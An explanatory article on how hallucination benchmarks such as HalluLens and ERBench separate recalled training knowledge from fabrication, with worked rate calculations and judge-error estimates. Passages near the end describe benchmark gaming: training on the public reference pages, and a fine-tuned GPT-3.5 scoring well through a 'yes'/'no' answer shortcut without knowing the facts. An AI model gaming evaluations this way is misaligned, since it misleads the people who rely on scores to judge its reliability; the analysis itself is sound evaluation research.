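# Telling recalled training knowledge from hallucination in benchmarks for extrinsic hallucination

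## What counts as an extrinsic hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that usually includes much of the public web, by adjusting the model's parameters (billions of numbers) until its predictions fit those documents well. The trained parameters hold some of the corpus's content, but not the documents themselves. When a user asks who relieved General MacArthur in 1951, the model answers without looking anything up, unless its developer has connected it to a search engine or another outside source. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls models that rely on their parameters alone "parametric models" and those that can consult outside sources "tool-augmented models". Recall is easiest to study in parametric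 models, since no search result can have supplied the answer.

*Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, explains that models encode patterns in their training data and do not access that data exactly. A model can learn a false claim that many documents repeat, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, just as it learns any other pattern. According to the guide, there was also no straightforward and affordable way, as of 2023, to trace a sentence of output back to particular training documents. A false answer may therefore be a falsehood the model learned or something it made up. A true answer may also have been either learned or made up, because made-up answers are sometimes right.

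*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as generated content that is not consistent with the model's training data and that the prompt can neither support nor refute. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the text in the prompt. The paper distinguishes both from factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world, regardless of the training data. These definitions come from one benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), and other researchers use the same terms differently.

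### From news summaries to training data

The word hallucination was used earlier in computer vision for something useful, such as filling in the missing parts of an image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). In machine translation, it came to mean a translation unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination developed in research on automatic summaries.

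Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC news articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked every part of a summary that the article did not support. They labelled a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. In an intrinsic example, one system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article had mentioned Khan only as a likely rival in the contest for mayor. In an extrinsic example, a pretrained GPT model and the journalist both gave the year of the election as "2016" in their summaries of the same article, which never states the year.

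The year is correct, but Maynez and colleagues still count it as an extrinsic hallucination, because they apply the label whether or not the added information is true. Of the journalists' own sentences, 73.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination, a higher share than for any of the four systems, because journalists tend to add things that the body of the article leaves out. The systems' additions were much less reliable, and over 90% of their extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Even so, Maynez and colleagues considered true additions from background knowledge acceptable if they improve the summary.

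Ji and colleagues extended the division to all of text generation. In their survey, they define an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and they note that such output may be correct and even helpful. Unlike most later writers, they say a model is hallucinating when it recites someone's phone number from its training corpus, because the number does not appear in the task's source text. Under the definition that Bang and colleagues later adopted, the recited number counts as recall, and so does the year 2016 if the model's training data covered the election.

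The older definition became hard to apply when people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source document, because almost everything in the answer is then "unverifiable from the source". Many researchers now judge the answer against the real world instead. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work on language models had by then restricted the word to statements that are non-factual or that invent unverifiable knowledge, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* still defines extrinsic hallucinations as factually incorrect with respect to the real world. Others use the training data as the reference. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) defined hallucination as fabricated text with little or no grounding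 in the training data. They illustrate the difference between grounded and true with the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. If the training data includes text that makes this claim, a model that repeats it is wrong but is not hallucinating under their definition.

Two years later Bang and colleagues based a benchmark on the training-data definition, and two of its three tests for extrinsic hallucination use questions generated from Wikipedia pages. A survey from the same year, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), still uses the older sense, in which extrinsic hallucination is added content that cannot be verified from the source and may well be accurate. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name alone which of three quantities a reported rate of extrinsic hallucination refers to.

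### One question, five kinds of answer

Bang and colleagues illustrate their definition with the question "When was the latest Summer Olympics?", asked in December 2024. The correct answer was then the 2024 Paris Games. A model with training data up to September 2023 answers Tokyo, in 2021. This answer is outdated and therefore a failure of factuality, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data. An answer naming Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, is a hallucination.

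The table includes two further cases. In the first, a model's corpus contains nothing about the 2024 Games, and the model produces "Paris, 2024" only because Paris is the sort of city that hosts such events. In the second, another model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, which benchmark makers call a refusal.

| Case | Answer in December 2024 | True? | Supported by the training data? | Extrinsic hallucination (Bang and colleagues)? | Accuracy score |
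|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled and true | "Paris, 2024", from a model trained on reports of the Games | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| Recalled but outdated | "Tokyo, 2021", from a model trained to September 2023 | No | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Made up and false | "Cape Town" | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Made up and true by luck | "Paris, 2024", from a model whose corpus is silent on the 2024 Games | Yes | No | Yes | Right |
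| Refused | "I don't know" | No claim made | No claim made | No | Wrong |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It sorts the five cases into only two groups, counting recall and luck as right, and stale memory, invention and refusal as wrong.

Counting refusals as errors matters a good deal in practice. When Bang and colleagues tested 2024 models on short questions, Mistral-7B had much higher accuracy than Llama-3.1-8B, 17.34% against 8.73%. But Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.09% of the questions and Mistral-7B only 7.77%, so Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to about 8% of all questions and Mistral-7B to about 75%. Bang and colleagues therefore report refusals separately and compute a hallucination rate, the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

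A model may give a wrong answer but add that it is unsure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that the usual scoring treats such an answer like a confident error. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, marks a hedged wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to adopt this rule. They audited text-related papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

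Excluding refusals still groups "Tokyo" with "Cape Town", and recalled answers with lucky guesses. How much the lucky guesses matter depends on the kind of question. Agrawal and colleagues asked models for titles of computer science publications and remark that correct titles from outside the training data seemed "quite rare", as one would expect when a title can be worded in so many ways. A question about a host city or a year has far fewer possible answers, so a guess has a real chance of being right.

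*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) reports a much larger figure. Stolfo gave models relevant documents, had them write long answers, and checked each sentence against those documents and the five closest documents from a training corpus. For Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, about 25% of the output containing a correct answer had support in neither place. This is not a rate of lucky guesses, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words, and on inspection many of the unsupported sentences put the right names into false or nonsensical statements. The search for Falcon may also have missed some support, because it used a public web corpus similar to the model's own. The study does show that an answer can contain the expected words while the sentence around them has no visible basis in the supplied documents or the training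 data.

A document in the prompt changes the classification again. In another example from Bang and colleagues, the user supplies a text stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the text, they were held. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but commits an intrinsic hallucination, because the answer contradicts the supplied text.

### In the corpus, in the parameters, in the answer

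The word "recalled" in the table covers three separate questions: whether the fact was in the training data, whether the model stored it, and whether this answer drew on what it had stored.

Anyone with access to the training corpus can in principle search it to check whether it contained a fact. Agrawal and colleagues concede that a perfect test for hallucination would require such access. They could manage without it only because publication titles are easy to find on the web, so a web search is a fair substitute for searching the corpus.

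It is harder to establish whether a model has stored a fact, because training may leave no usable trace of something the corpus mentions only once. Bang and colleagues list limited exposure to a topic among the causes of hallucination, along with its complete absence from the training data. Kim and colleagues state that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, because the knowledge may be stored but out of reach, or may never have been in the training data. They instead measure whether some rewording of the question brings out the right answer.

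A model may have stored a fact and still not use it in a given answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier studies that hallucination can come from a failure to retrieve, compare or apply knowledge under a particular prompt, as well as from missing knowledge. The same answer, "Cape Town", could come from a model that has stored the Tokyo Games and would name them if the user phrased the question differently, or from a model with no stored knowledge of any recent Games.

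The three questions are linked, but only in one direction. An answer can draw on a stored fact only if the model stored it, which requires that the training data contained the fact or the material from which to infer it. But a model might not store a fact that is in its training data, and it might not use a fact it has stored. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used a stored fact, since it may be a guess.

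This exposes a gap in Bang and colleagues' definition, which covers how an answer relates to the training data but not how the model produced it. If the corpus contained a few reports of the Paris Games that left no trace in the model's parameters, the lucky guess of "Paris, 2024" would be consistent with the training data. By the letter of the definition, it would no longer be a hallucination, although the model would still be guessing. Separating recall from fabrication requires knowing whether the answer drew on stored knowledge, and consistency with the corpus is at best indirect evidence of that.

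### Training data or the world as the reference

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality for two main reasons. First, judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and open to dispute, whereas consistency with the training data depends only on what the model was given. Second, the remedies differ. A model that declines when it is uncertain will hallucinate less without knowing anything more, while supplying documents at the time of the question can correct outdated facts. Agrawal and colleagues similarly note that a cleaner corpus may reduce errors that come from the corpus, but it is much less clear that better data would reduce fabrications.

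Liu and colleagues (June 2026) instead require anyone who reports a hallucination to first declare a reference world, a view and a conflict policy. The reference world is the source that determines what is true, the view is the part of that world available to the model, and the conflict policy is the rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. The evaluator then breaks the output into single claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. Formally, an output *y* to an input *x* contains a hallucination under a reference world *W* and a conflict policy *P* if and only if at least one claim *c* in *y* has the truth value *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

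One of their examples is the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which the model answers with Haruki Murakami. The reference world consists of real-world facts from authoritative sources, the view is empty because the model has only its parameters to go on, and the policy ranks real-world facts above the model's memory. Jon Fosse won the prize, so the claim is false and the output is a hallucination. The label does not depend on the training data, so a model whose corpus ended before the announcement gets the same label as one whose corpus mentioned Fosse's prize hundreds of times.

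If the reference is the world of December 2024, two rows of the table change. "Tokyo, 2021" becomes a hallucination, and the lucky guess "Paris, 2024" no longer counts as a hallucination. Only in these two rows does the truth of the answer differ from whether the training data supports it.

Liu and colleagues allow a bounded, dated collection of documents to serve as the reference world. If the training corpus played that role, "Tokyo, 2021" would be true, but their framework would still differ from Bang and colleagues' definition on claims the corpus doesn't settle. Liu and colleagues label such claims unknown, and an unknown claim is not automatically a hallucination. In their example, a model states that Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million, and they mark the claim unknown. For Bang and colleagues, unsupported detail of this sort is the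 typical extrinsic hallucination.

One could remove the difference by adding a rule that the reference world is complete, so that whatever it omits is false. Liu and colleagues adopt such a rule for a web page, whose code lists every button on it. The rule would be too strict for a training corpus, because it would count sound inferences as false along with inventions. For example, the training data of a model trained to September 2023 will say that Paris was due to hold the Games in the summer of 2024. If the model is told that it is now December 2024, it might reasonably infer that the latest Games were in Paris, although no document in its corpus reports them. Maynez and colleagues had exempted anything that a reader could infer from the article. Bang and colleagues' definition has no such clause, so whoever applies it must decide whether the inference is "consistent with the training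 data".

Their definition also becomes more lenient as the corpus grows. They write that an answer supported by any part of the training data is not a hallucination, even where other parts contradict it. A corpus that runs to 2023 still contains articles from 2016 that call the Rio Games the latest, so a model that answers "Rio" when asked about the latest Games would seem not to be hallucinating. The same holds for myths, jokes and fiction that the corpus presents as fact. A chatbot that tells a user that people use only 10% of their brains misinforms the user, but a benchmark that followed the definition exactly would not count the answer as a hallucination.

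Liu and colleagues' approach avoids this, and anyone with a public reference source can apply it without knowing what the model was trained on. But it doesn't identify the cause of an error. If the real world is the reference, a stale answer and an invented one receive the same label, though the first calls for newer data and the second for a model that refuses more readily. For questions without a source document, "hallucination" then means little more than "false statement". Liu and colleagues try to keep the term narrower by reserving it for errors in a model's picture of the world and excluding cases in which training has rewarded a model for sounding sure when it is uncertain. But the formal definition covers only the claims in the output, so a confident false claim meets it whatever the cause.

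The training-data definition is the more useful of the two for telling recall from fabrication, because it at least separates "Tokyo" from "Cape Town". However, evaluators usually can't access the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts Bang and colleagues' distinction with a small change of wording, defining an extrinsic hallucination as one unsupported by knowledge that the model is "expected to have encountered" during training. This wording matches what evaluators do without the corpus. They test a model against what they expect it to have read, so the accuracy of their results depends on the accuracy of that expectation.

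## Questions generated from reference texts

Bang and colleagues assume that the developers of most advanced models included Wikipedia in the training data, so they treat a wrong answer about a Wikipedia page as a hallucination rather than a sign of missing training data. Agnimo and colleagues call this assumption a documented approximation. It may fail for a particular model, but a reader knows which documents it covers. Two tasks in HalluLens depend on it. PreciseWikiQA asks for a word or phrase, and LongWiki asks for at least a paragraph.

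### From a Wikipedia page to a marked answer

PreciseWikiQA takes its reference texts from GoodWiki, a public collection of 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages as they stood on September 4, 2023. Training data probably mention the Second World War far more often than *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, so a test with many obscure topics would be harder than a test with few. To keep the difficulty steady from one test to the next, Bang and colleagues sort the pages by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a page from the rest of Wikipedia. The standard formula for the centrality *c* of a page *x* is

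*c*(*x*) = Σ 1/*d*(*y*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all other pages *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A page with no path to *x* adds nothing. If three pages link to *x* directly and four more are two links away, then *x* scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Bang and colleagues use this score as a stand-in for how often the page's content appears in training data, which they can't count directly.

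They divide the pages into ten bins, from 0 (hardest) to 9 (easiest), and draw 500 pages at random from each. They then pick one section at random from each page, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a question about it. The question must be objective, answerable from the section alone, and specific enough to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the section. In a separate step, the same model answers the question from the section, and this becomes the gold answer. If the section doesn't contain an answer, the model writes a new question. A filter removes any question whose gold answer is longer than ten words. This process produces 5,000 question-answer pairs. The tested model sees only the questions, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?"

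Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also judges the responses. It first decides whether a response is a refusal. If not, it compares the response with the gold answer and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers as hallucinations because, they argue, every question has an answer. They don't count a response that disputes the question's premise as a refusal, because they consider all the premises valid.

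This procedure is stricter than the definition it is meant to apply, which accepts an answer that any part of the training data supports. The judge compares the answer with one phrase from one section, so a model that correctly recalls a different figure from a newspaper gets the same label as a model that invents one. A recalled answer can also get that label if the page has changed since September 2023 and the model learned the newer version. Bang and colleagues suggest that developers use a version of Wikipedia that matches their own training data.

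The procedure is also more lenient in one way, because it doesn't rule out lucky guesses. One sample question is about where the film *Honeyland* ranked among the best foreign films of 2019 in a survey of critics. A model that has never read about the survey could guess a low number and be right.

### Refusals, errors and correct answers

Besides the hallucination rate, *h*, which covers only attempted answers, Bang and colleagues report two shares of all questions: the false refusal rate, *r*, and the correct answer rate, *c*, which is the same as accuracy. They call the refusals false because they assume that the model has met the relevant fact in training. Any two of the three rates determine the third:

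*c* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*).

OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4.13% of the questions and was wrong in 45.15% of its attempts. It therefore attempted 95.87% of the questions and answered 54.85% of those correctly. Multiplying these rates (0.9587 × 0.5485) gives the reported correct answer rate of 52.59%, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Readers can check published tables with the same calculation, because a row whose figures don't match contains an error or uses a different denominator.

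The table gives results for five of the thirteen models that Bang and colleagues tested, all from 2024. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 43.28% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 11.61% |
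| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.03% | 37.30% | 30.08% | 17.89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% | 40.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.85% | 85.22% | 12.73% | 73.42% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate of all thirteen models, and GPT-4o had the highest correct answer rate. Neither figure shows which model had stored more of Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-405B may have refused many questions it could have answered, or it may have refused mainly the ones it would have got wrong. Its refusals were somewhat selective, since the Llama models refused more often on the most obscure pages. Its hallucination rate also stayed roughly level from the hardest bin to the easiest, while GPT-4o, which seldom refused, made more errors on obscure topics.

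Llama-3.3-70B attempted 32 more questions in every hundred than Llama-3.1-70B, giving about 10 more correct answers and 22 more wrong ones. If the two models had stored roughly the same facts, which is plausible but unproven, the older model could have correctly answered only about three in ten of those extra questions. Most of its "false" refusals on them would then have been accurate, because it lacked the answers.

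Later HalluLens results cover open models, many of them small. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. They kept the PreciseWikiQA procedure but used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to write the questions and judge the answers. LLaDA2.0-mini, a 16-billion-parameter diffusion model from 2025, refused 5.86% of the questions and was wrong on 89.89% of those it attempted. This result is no better than those of small models from 2024, and it is weak evidence of how GPT-4o's successors would do.

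In one comparison, Guo and Tan pair Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose developers started from Qwen2.5-7B's trained parameters and therefore from the same stored knowledge. Before instruction tuning, Dream-7B was wrong in 92.54% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-7B in 89.06%. Guo and Tan attribute the gap mainly to the way diffusion models generate text, though they acknowledge that the conversion also changed the parameters. If they are right, some of Dream-7B's errors concern facts that it still stored but failed to recall. PreciseWikiQA scores these recall failures the same as invented answers.

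*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports HalluLens results for newer open models, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Its hallucination rates are shares of all questions, so they are not comparable with those of Bang and colleagues, which leave out questions the model refused. The difference matters most for models that refuse often. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, hallucinates on 11.61% of all questions but on 26.84% of those it does not refuse.

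### What a perfect model would score

A model that knew every answer and never refused would not reach 100% on PreciseWikiQA, because some gold answers are wrong and the judge makes mistakes. Bang and colleagues had people check 250 of the generated question-answer pairs against the reference text. They found that 243 of the gold answers (97.2%) were correct and two more were partly correct. The paper reports that the annotators could not verify 0.02% of the pairs, which would be less than one pair. A proportion of 0.02 would be five pairs, which would bring the total to 250. The judge's verdicts on correctness were accurate in 95.56% of cases.

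Suppose that the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers, and that its errors have nothing to do with errors in the gold answers. The perfect model's answer then matches the gold answer 97.2% of the time, and the judge accepts 95.56% of these matches. In the other 2.8% of cases the model's answer is right and the gold answer is wrong, so the model gets credit only when the judge slips, which happens 4.44% of the time. The expected score is

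0.972 × 0.9556 + 0.028 × 0.0444 ≈ 0.930.

So the perfect model would appear to hallucinate in about 7% of its answers. The judge is also only 96.67% accurate at recognizing refusals. If it mistook 3.33% of the perfect model's answers for refusals, the correct answer rate would drop to about 90%.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption of equal error rates, since Bang and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for right and wrong answers together. A judge probably makes few mistakes when a response repeats the gold answer word for word, and more when it is phrased differently or only partly right. If the judge never rejected a matching answer, the perfect model would score about 97%. Guo and Tan found a lower agreement of 88.0% between Gemini-2.5-Flash and the majority vote of three annotators, on 100 responses labelled correct, incorrect or refusal. With that error rate, the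 ceiling would be about 86%.

Running the same calculation backwards can correct the scores of real models. If a model's attempts are truly right with probability *t*, the judge should accept a share of 0.0444 + 0.9112 × 0.972*t*. Solving for *t* lowers the hallucination rate of GPT-4o from 45.15% to about 43% and that of Llama-3.1-405B from 26.84% to about 22%, but raises that of Qwen2.5-7B from 85.22% to about 88%. Random marking errors make good models look worse and poor models look better, which narrows the gaps between these three without changing their order. These errors will matter more as models improve, because a true hallucination rate of 2% would be hard to tell from one of 4%.

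Neither check covers questions that have a second correct answer outside the reference text. The annotators judged each gold answer by that text alone, so they would not have noticed these questions. A model that recalled the second answer would be marked wrong.

### LongWiki: checking an answer claim by claim

A paragraph can mix recalled facts with invented ones, and a single label for the whole answer wouldn't show which are which. For LongWiki, Bang and colleagues have a model write questions that call for longer answers, such as one asking for a description of the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. They again start from one section of a GoodWiki page, and they discard questions that the section can't answer or whose trial answer is shorter than four sentences. The final set has 250 questions, 50 from each of the five easier bins. They leave out the obscure pages because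 models would refuse too many of those questions, so LongWiki doesn't test the rare facts on which models are most likely to make things up.

After setting refusals aside, the evaluation proceeds in three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B breaks the answer into small claims that someone could check. In the example that Bang and colleagues give, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress yields three claims: it has a chrysanthemum design, a white background and a square shape. The sentence also states that the design is smaller than on a similar flag. No claim covers this, so an error there would not affect the score.
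2. A search program collects the page behind the question and other Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from the question. It cuts them into passages of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and selects the five passages most similar to the claim.
3. Llama-3.1-405B decides whether these five passages support the claim.

If an answer contains *N* claims and the judge finds *S* of them supported, its precision is *S*/*N*. Precision alone would reward a model for making one safe statement and stopping, so Bang and colleagues also compute recall at 32 claims, which is *S*/32, capped at 1. Recall here means how much supported material the answer contains compared with a target of 32 claims, not what the model remembers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported,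 has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 66.7%.

Dream-7B-Instruct, the version of Dream-7B trained to follow instructions, shows why precision isn't enough. In Guo and Tan's tests, its precision was 95.0%, far above any other model's. But it refused to answer or left the answer blank nearly every time, and the few answers it gave contained a median of two claims, against 54 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two supported claims out of a target of 32 give a recall of about 6%, and its average F1 was 12.2%.

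GPT-4o did best in the original tests, with a precision of 71.03%, a recall of 84.89% and an F1 of 75.80%. (Each measure is averaged over the questions, so the F1 differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall.) Llama-3.1-405B had a precision of only 56.94%, although it had made fewer errors than GPT-4o when it attempted short questions. It refused 56.77% of the short questions in PreciseWikiQA but only 8.93% of the LongWiki questions, which were on better-known topics. It apparently didn't leave uncertain details out of its long answers in the way that it declined short questions. Claude-3-haiku, a small Anthropic model, had a higher precision than Llama, at 65.24%, but a lower recall, at 58.95%.

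These scores depend on whether the search finds the right passages. A true claim counts as unsupported if none of the five passages confirms it, so a model can lose points for remembering something correctly. Suppose an answer makes 40 claims, of which 32 are true and appear in Wikipedia. Its precision should be 80%, its recall 100% and its F1 88.9%. If the search misses the evidence for four of those 32 claims, precision falls to 70%, recall to 87.5% and F1 to 77.8%. An answer with 50 supported claims could lose four without its recall falling, although its precision would still drop.

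Bang and colleagues checked 500 claims by hand to see how often this happens. For 15.4% of the claims, the search missed relevant evidence that the annotators could find in Wikipedia. This 15.4% consists of 6.8% where the final verdict was still right and 8.6% where it was wrong. The automatic verdict agreed with the annotators' for only 76.8% of all claims, so most of the disagreements must have some other cause, such as the judge misreading the passages it was given.

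The judge's training knowledge may explain some of the verdicts that were correct despite poor evidence. For the claim that human hair consists of keratin, the search missed the best evidence, and Bang and colleagues suspect that the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, relied on what it had learned in training. This corrects some errors, but it also means that the verdict no longer depends on Wikipedia alone. If the judge and the tested model both learned the same false claim, the judge might accept it without any evidence.

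Another 5% of the claims could not be verified anywhere in Wikipedia. Some may be invented, and others may come from books or news articles in the training data, but LongWiki counts both as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues decided against searching the whole web because that would test claims against current knowledge, including things published after the model's training ended. Using only Wikipedia keeps the reference text closer to the training data, but it penalizes a model for anything it learned elsewhere, so LongWiki measures agreement with Wikipedia more directly than it measures recall.

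Guo and Tan narrowed the search further, to the single page each question was generated from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a precision of 39.1% in their tests, compared with 44.53% in the original tests. Searching fewer passages would lower the score, but Guo and Tan also changed the model that writes the questions and checks the claims, so the cause is uncertain.

### Whether new questions prevent leakage

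Many benchmarks are available on the web, so their questions and answers can end up in the training data. A model can then score well by repeating the answers. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that this has probably happened with two widely used benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. To prevent this, they generate questions dynamically, and they call the resulting test, PreciseWikiQA, "ungameable".

Dynamic generation is useful only if scores from different sets of questions are comparable. Bang and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times and found that the standard deviation of each model's scores averaged 0.64 percentage points for the false refusal rate, 1.01 for the hallucination rate and 0.56 for the correct answer rate. Drawing 5,000 questions at random from a very large pool would produce average deviations of about 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 points for these models, so nearly all of the variation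 is ordinary sampling error. With only 250 questions, the LongWiki scores vary somewhat more, with standard deviations of 0.95 points for precision and 1.85 for recall.

However, all three runs used the same model to write the questions and judge the answers. When Guo and Tan replaced it with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the false refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 13.85% to 18.80%, and its correct answer rate fell from 12.73% to 10.62%. The change in the refusal rate is nearly eight times the average deviation between runs. So a difference of a few points between two papers may reflect the question writer or the judge rather than the tested models. Comparing a model from 2026 with GPT-4o would require testing both with the same setup.

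New questions stop a model from repeating a memorized answer key, but they don't stop a developer from training on the reference texts. GoodWiki is public, and each run uses about one in nine of its pages. The code is public too, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes using it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to generate questions for a study of hallucination detection. A developer could use it to generate several questions for every section of all 44,754 pages, then train a model on the answers. The model would then have practised many of the facts tested in the next official run, even if the questions were worded differently.

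Whether extra training on the GoodWiki pages would be cheating is debatable. The benchmark relies on the assumption that the model was trained on these pages, and extra training makes that assumption safer. A model that reproduced facts it learned this way would be recalling them, so its low hallucination rate on these pages would be genuine. But users ask about much more than GoodWiki covers, and the score would no longer indicate how often the model makes things up on other subjects. Dynamic generation makes it hard to train on the questions in advance, but the score is a useful sample of the model's behaviour only if developers don't single out the pages.

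### ERBench and questions from databases

*ERBench* (Kim et al., 2024) generates questions from relational databases, which store facts in linked tables, so no language model has to read a text and write the gold answer. It relies on functional dependencies, rules by which the values in some columns determine the value in another. In a table of films, for example, the year, one of the stars and the director together determine the title. A program can use this rule to ask whether there is a film from 2001 that stars Emma Watson and was directed by Chris Columbus. The right answer is yes, and the explanation should mention Harry Potter.

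The program can also build multi-step questions by joining tables. It can ask whether the director of the first Harry Potter film was born in the 1950s, which requires the model to identify Chris Columbus and then recall his birth year. ERBench also allows a form of dynamic generation, since the program can generate new questions when the database changes. Its gold answers are as reliable as the database and its rules, and Oh and colleagues leave responsibility for the rules to the database's owner.

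A yes-or-no question is much easier to guess than a question about a name, so ERBench also requires an explanation. A program searches the explanation for the expected name or title, allowing for some differences in spelling. Oh and colleagues manually checked 500 responses per model and found that this search was right about 95.5% of the time on average. Checking the explanation separates recall from guessing better than checking the answer alone. On questions about airports, GPT-4 correctly answered "yes" 68% of the time, but only 20% of its responses had both the correct answer and the expected value in the explanation. The other correct answers may have been guesses, or the model may have learned the fact but not mentioned it.

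Oh and colleagues define their hallucination rate as 1 − *A* − *M*, where *A* is the share of correct answers and *M* is the share of responses such as "I don't know". Bang and colleagues describe this rate as in line with their own, but it is a share of all questions, while theirs is a share of attempted questions. It also ignores the explanation given with each answer. Llama2, a Meta model from 2023, answered "no" to nearly every question. When Oh and colleagues reversed the airport questions so that "no" became the right answer, Llama2 had a hallucination rate of zero, although only 2% of its explanations contained the expected value.

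Their experiment with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) shows a kind of leakage that new questions can't prevent. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about 3,000 entries in a database of footballers and then tested it on all five of their databases. Its accuracy on airports, which were not in the training examples, rose from 13% to 94% on the original questions and from 0% to 91% on the reversed ones. Yet the expected value appeared in only 9% and 8% of the explanations, so GPT-3.5 had hardly learned more about airports. It had probably learned from the football questions that the answer is always "yes" to the original form and "no" to the reversed form. PreciseWikiQA is less exposed to this problem, because the form of a question about a name or a date doesn't reveal the answer.

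ERBench also handles the coverage assumption differently. Oh and colleagues ask each model whether it knows a film or a footballer, and in their main results they score it only on the entries it claims to know. This requires no assumption about the training corpus, but it relies on the model's own report, and a model that invents details about a film may also claim to know the film. Even a correct "yes" covers only the entry as a whole. A model's training data may include a good deal about a footballer but not his shirt number, which is one of the facts ERBench asks about.

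## What can be assumed about training data

Bang and colleagues designed their two Wikipedia tasks to catch modelling errors, in which a model gets a fact wrong although its training data contained it. They test for gaps in the training data separately, with questions about things that do not exist. This division depends on the coverage assumption, that the facts in the reference texts were in the tested model's training data. For any one fact, it combines four claims:

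1. The corpus contained the page.
2. The corpus contained a version of the page with the same answer as the reference text.
3. The passage with the fact survived filtering and deduplication (the removal of repeated text).
4. The model met the fact often enough to learn it.

When a model's training data is secret, the evidence on these claims comes from the model's answers and from open corpora, which may resemble the secret data.

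### Whether the page was in the corpus

The training corpora that researchers can inspect contain Wikipedia text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examines eight models whose training data is public or at least described. The Pile, a corpus made from 22 sources, includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the corpora for the RedPajama and OLMo models include copies from March 2023. RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages, excludes everything from wikipedia.org so that developers can add a clean copy separately, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it because other websites had copied the articles.

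A developer that doesn't disclose its corpus probably uses Wikipedia too, and would pick up copies from the web even without trying, but this is an argument by analogy. Cheng and colleagues also tested some models with undisclosed data, but left those results out of their main findings because they couldn't verify them.

Outsiders can seldom tell how a closed model's developer filtered the training data. C4, a corpus built from an April 2019 web crawl, excludes pages with obscene words, so a single quotation could remove an article. It also keeps only one copy of any three-sentence run that occurs more than once. A fact stated in repeated text therefore stays in the corpus but appears less often in training. A developer who adds a Wikipedia dump separately may not apply the web filters to it.

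### Which version of the page

Wikipedia changes constantly, so a corpus can contain the page without containing the answer. To find out which version a model knows best, Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to the text:

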